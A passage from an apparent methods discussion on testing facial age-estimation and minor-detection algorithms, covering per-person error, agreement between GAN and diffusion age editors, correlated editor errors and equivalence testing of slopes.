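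Part of an algorithm's error for a person also seems to last for years. NIST lets developers submit a function that receives an earlier photograph of the same person and their age at the time. Hanaoka reports that this extra information cut the average error of one Idemia algorithm from 3.02 to 1.99 years. Comparing photographs of the same person removes these lasting errors from the slope. NIST ran a test with earlier photographs on 209,450 images of people aged 15 to 50, so it already has pairs that could support a large study near age 18. It keeps its photographs private, so only NIST could run that study.

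### Agreement between different editors

When the slope from real photographs differs from the slope from edited ones, the real photographs can't show which editor caused the difference. To find out, the tester needs a second kind of editor, such as a diffusion model alongside a GAN, and the same range of rated ages. The second editor's slope is a + e₂, where e₂ is the detector's response to that editor's side effects. If the two editors' slopes match, their side effects either have little influence or happen to have the same influence.

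The match between the two editors' results is weaker evidence if the editors share the same errors. Suppose there is a 20% chance that side effects alone would produce a steep slope with the GAN, and the same chance with the diffusion model. If these errors were independent, both editors would mislead the tester 4% of the time. But both may have learned the same link between age and glasses. If the diffusion model misleads the tester in half the cases where the GAN does, the chance that both mislead is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%.

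Agreement with real photographs adds stronger evidence, because a change of camera is unrelated to a generator's faults. But a shared cue, such as glasses, could still affect all three slopes unless the tester removes or controls for it.

The tester should decide in advance how close the slopes must be, for example within 0.2, and require the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference to lie within that limit. Slopes of 0.80 and 0.72 would meet this requirement if the interval for their difference were 0.00 to 0.16. If the interval were −0.15 to 0.31, the result would be inconclusive because the test had too few people.

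A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no study that tested a minor detector with age edits, null edits and real photographs of the same people. Such a study is feasible because suitable editors exist and adult volunteers can provide portraits of themselves as teenagers.
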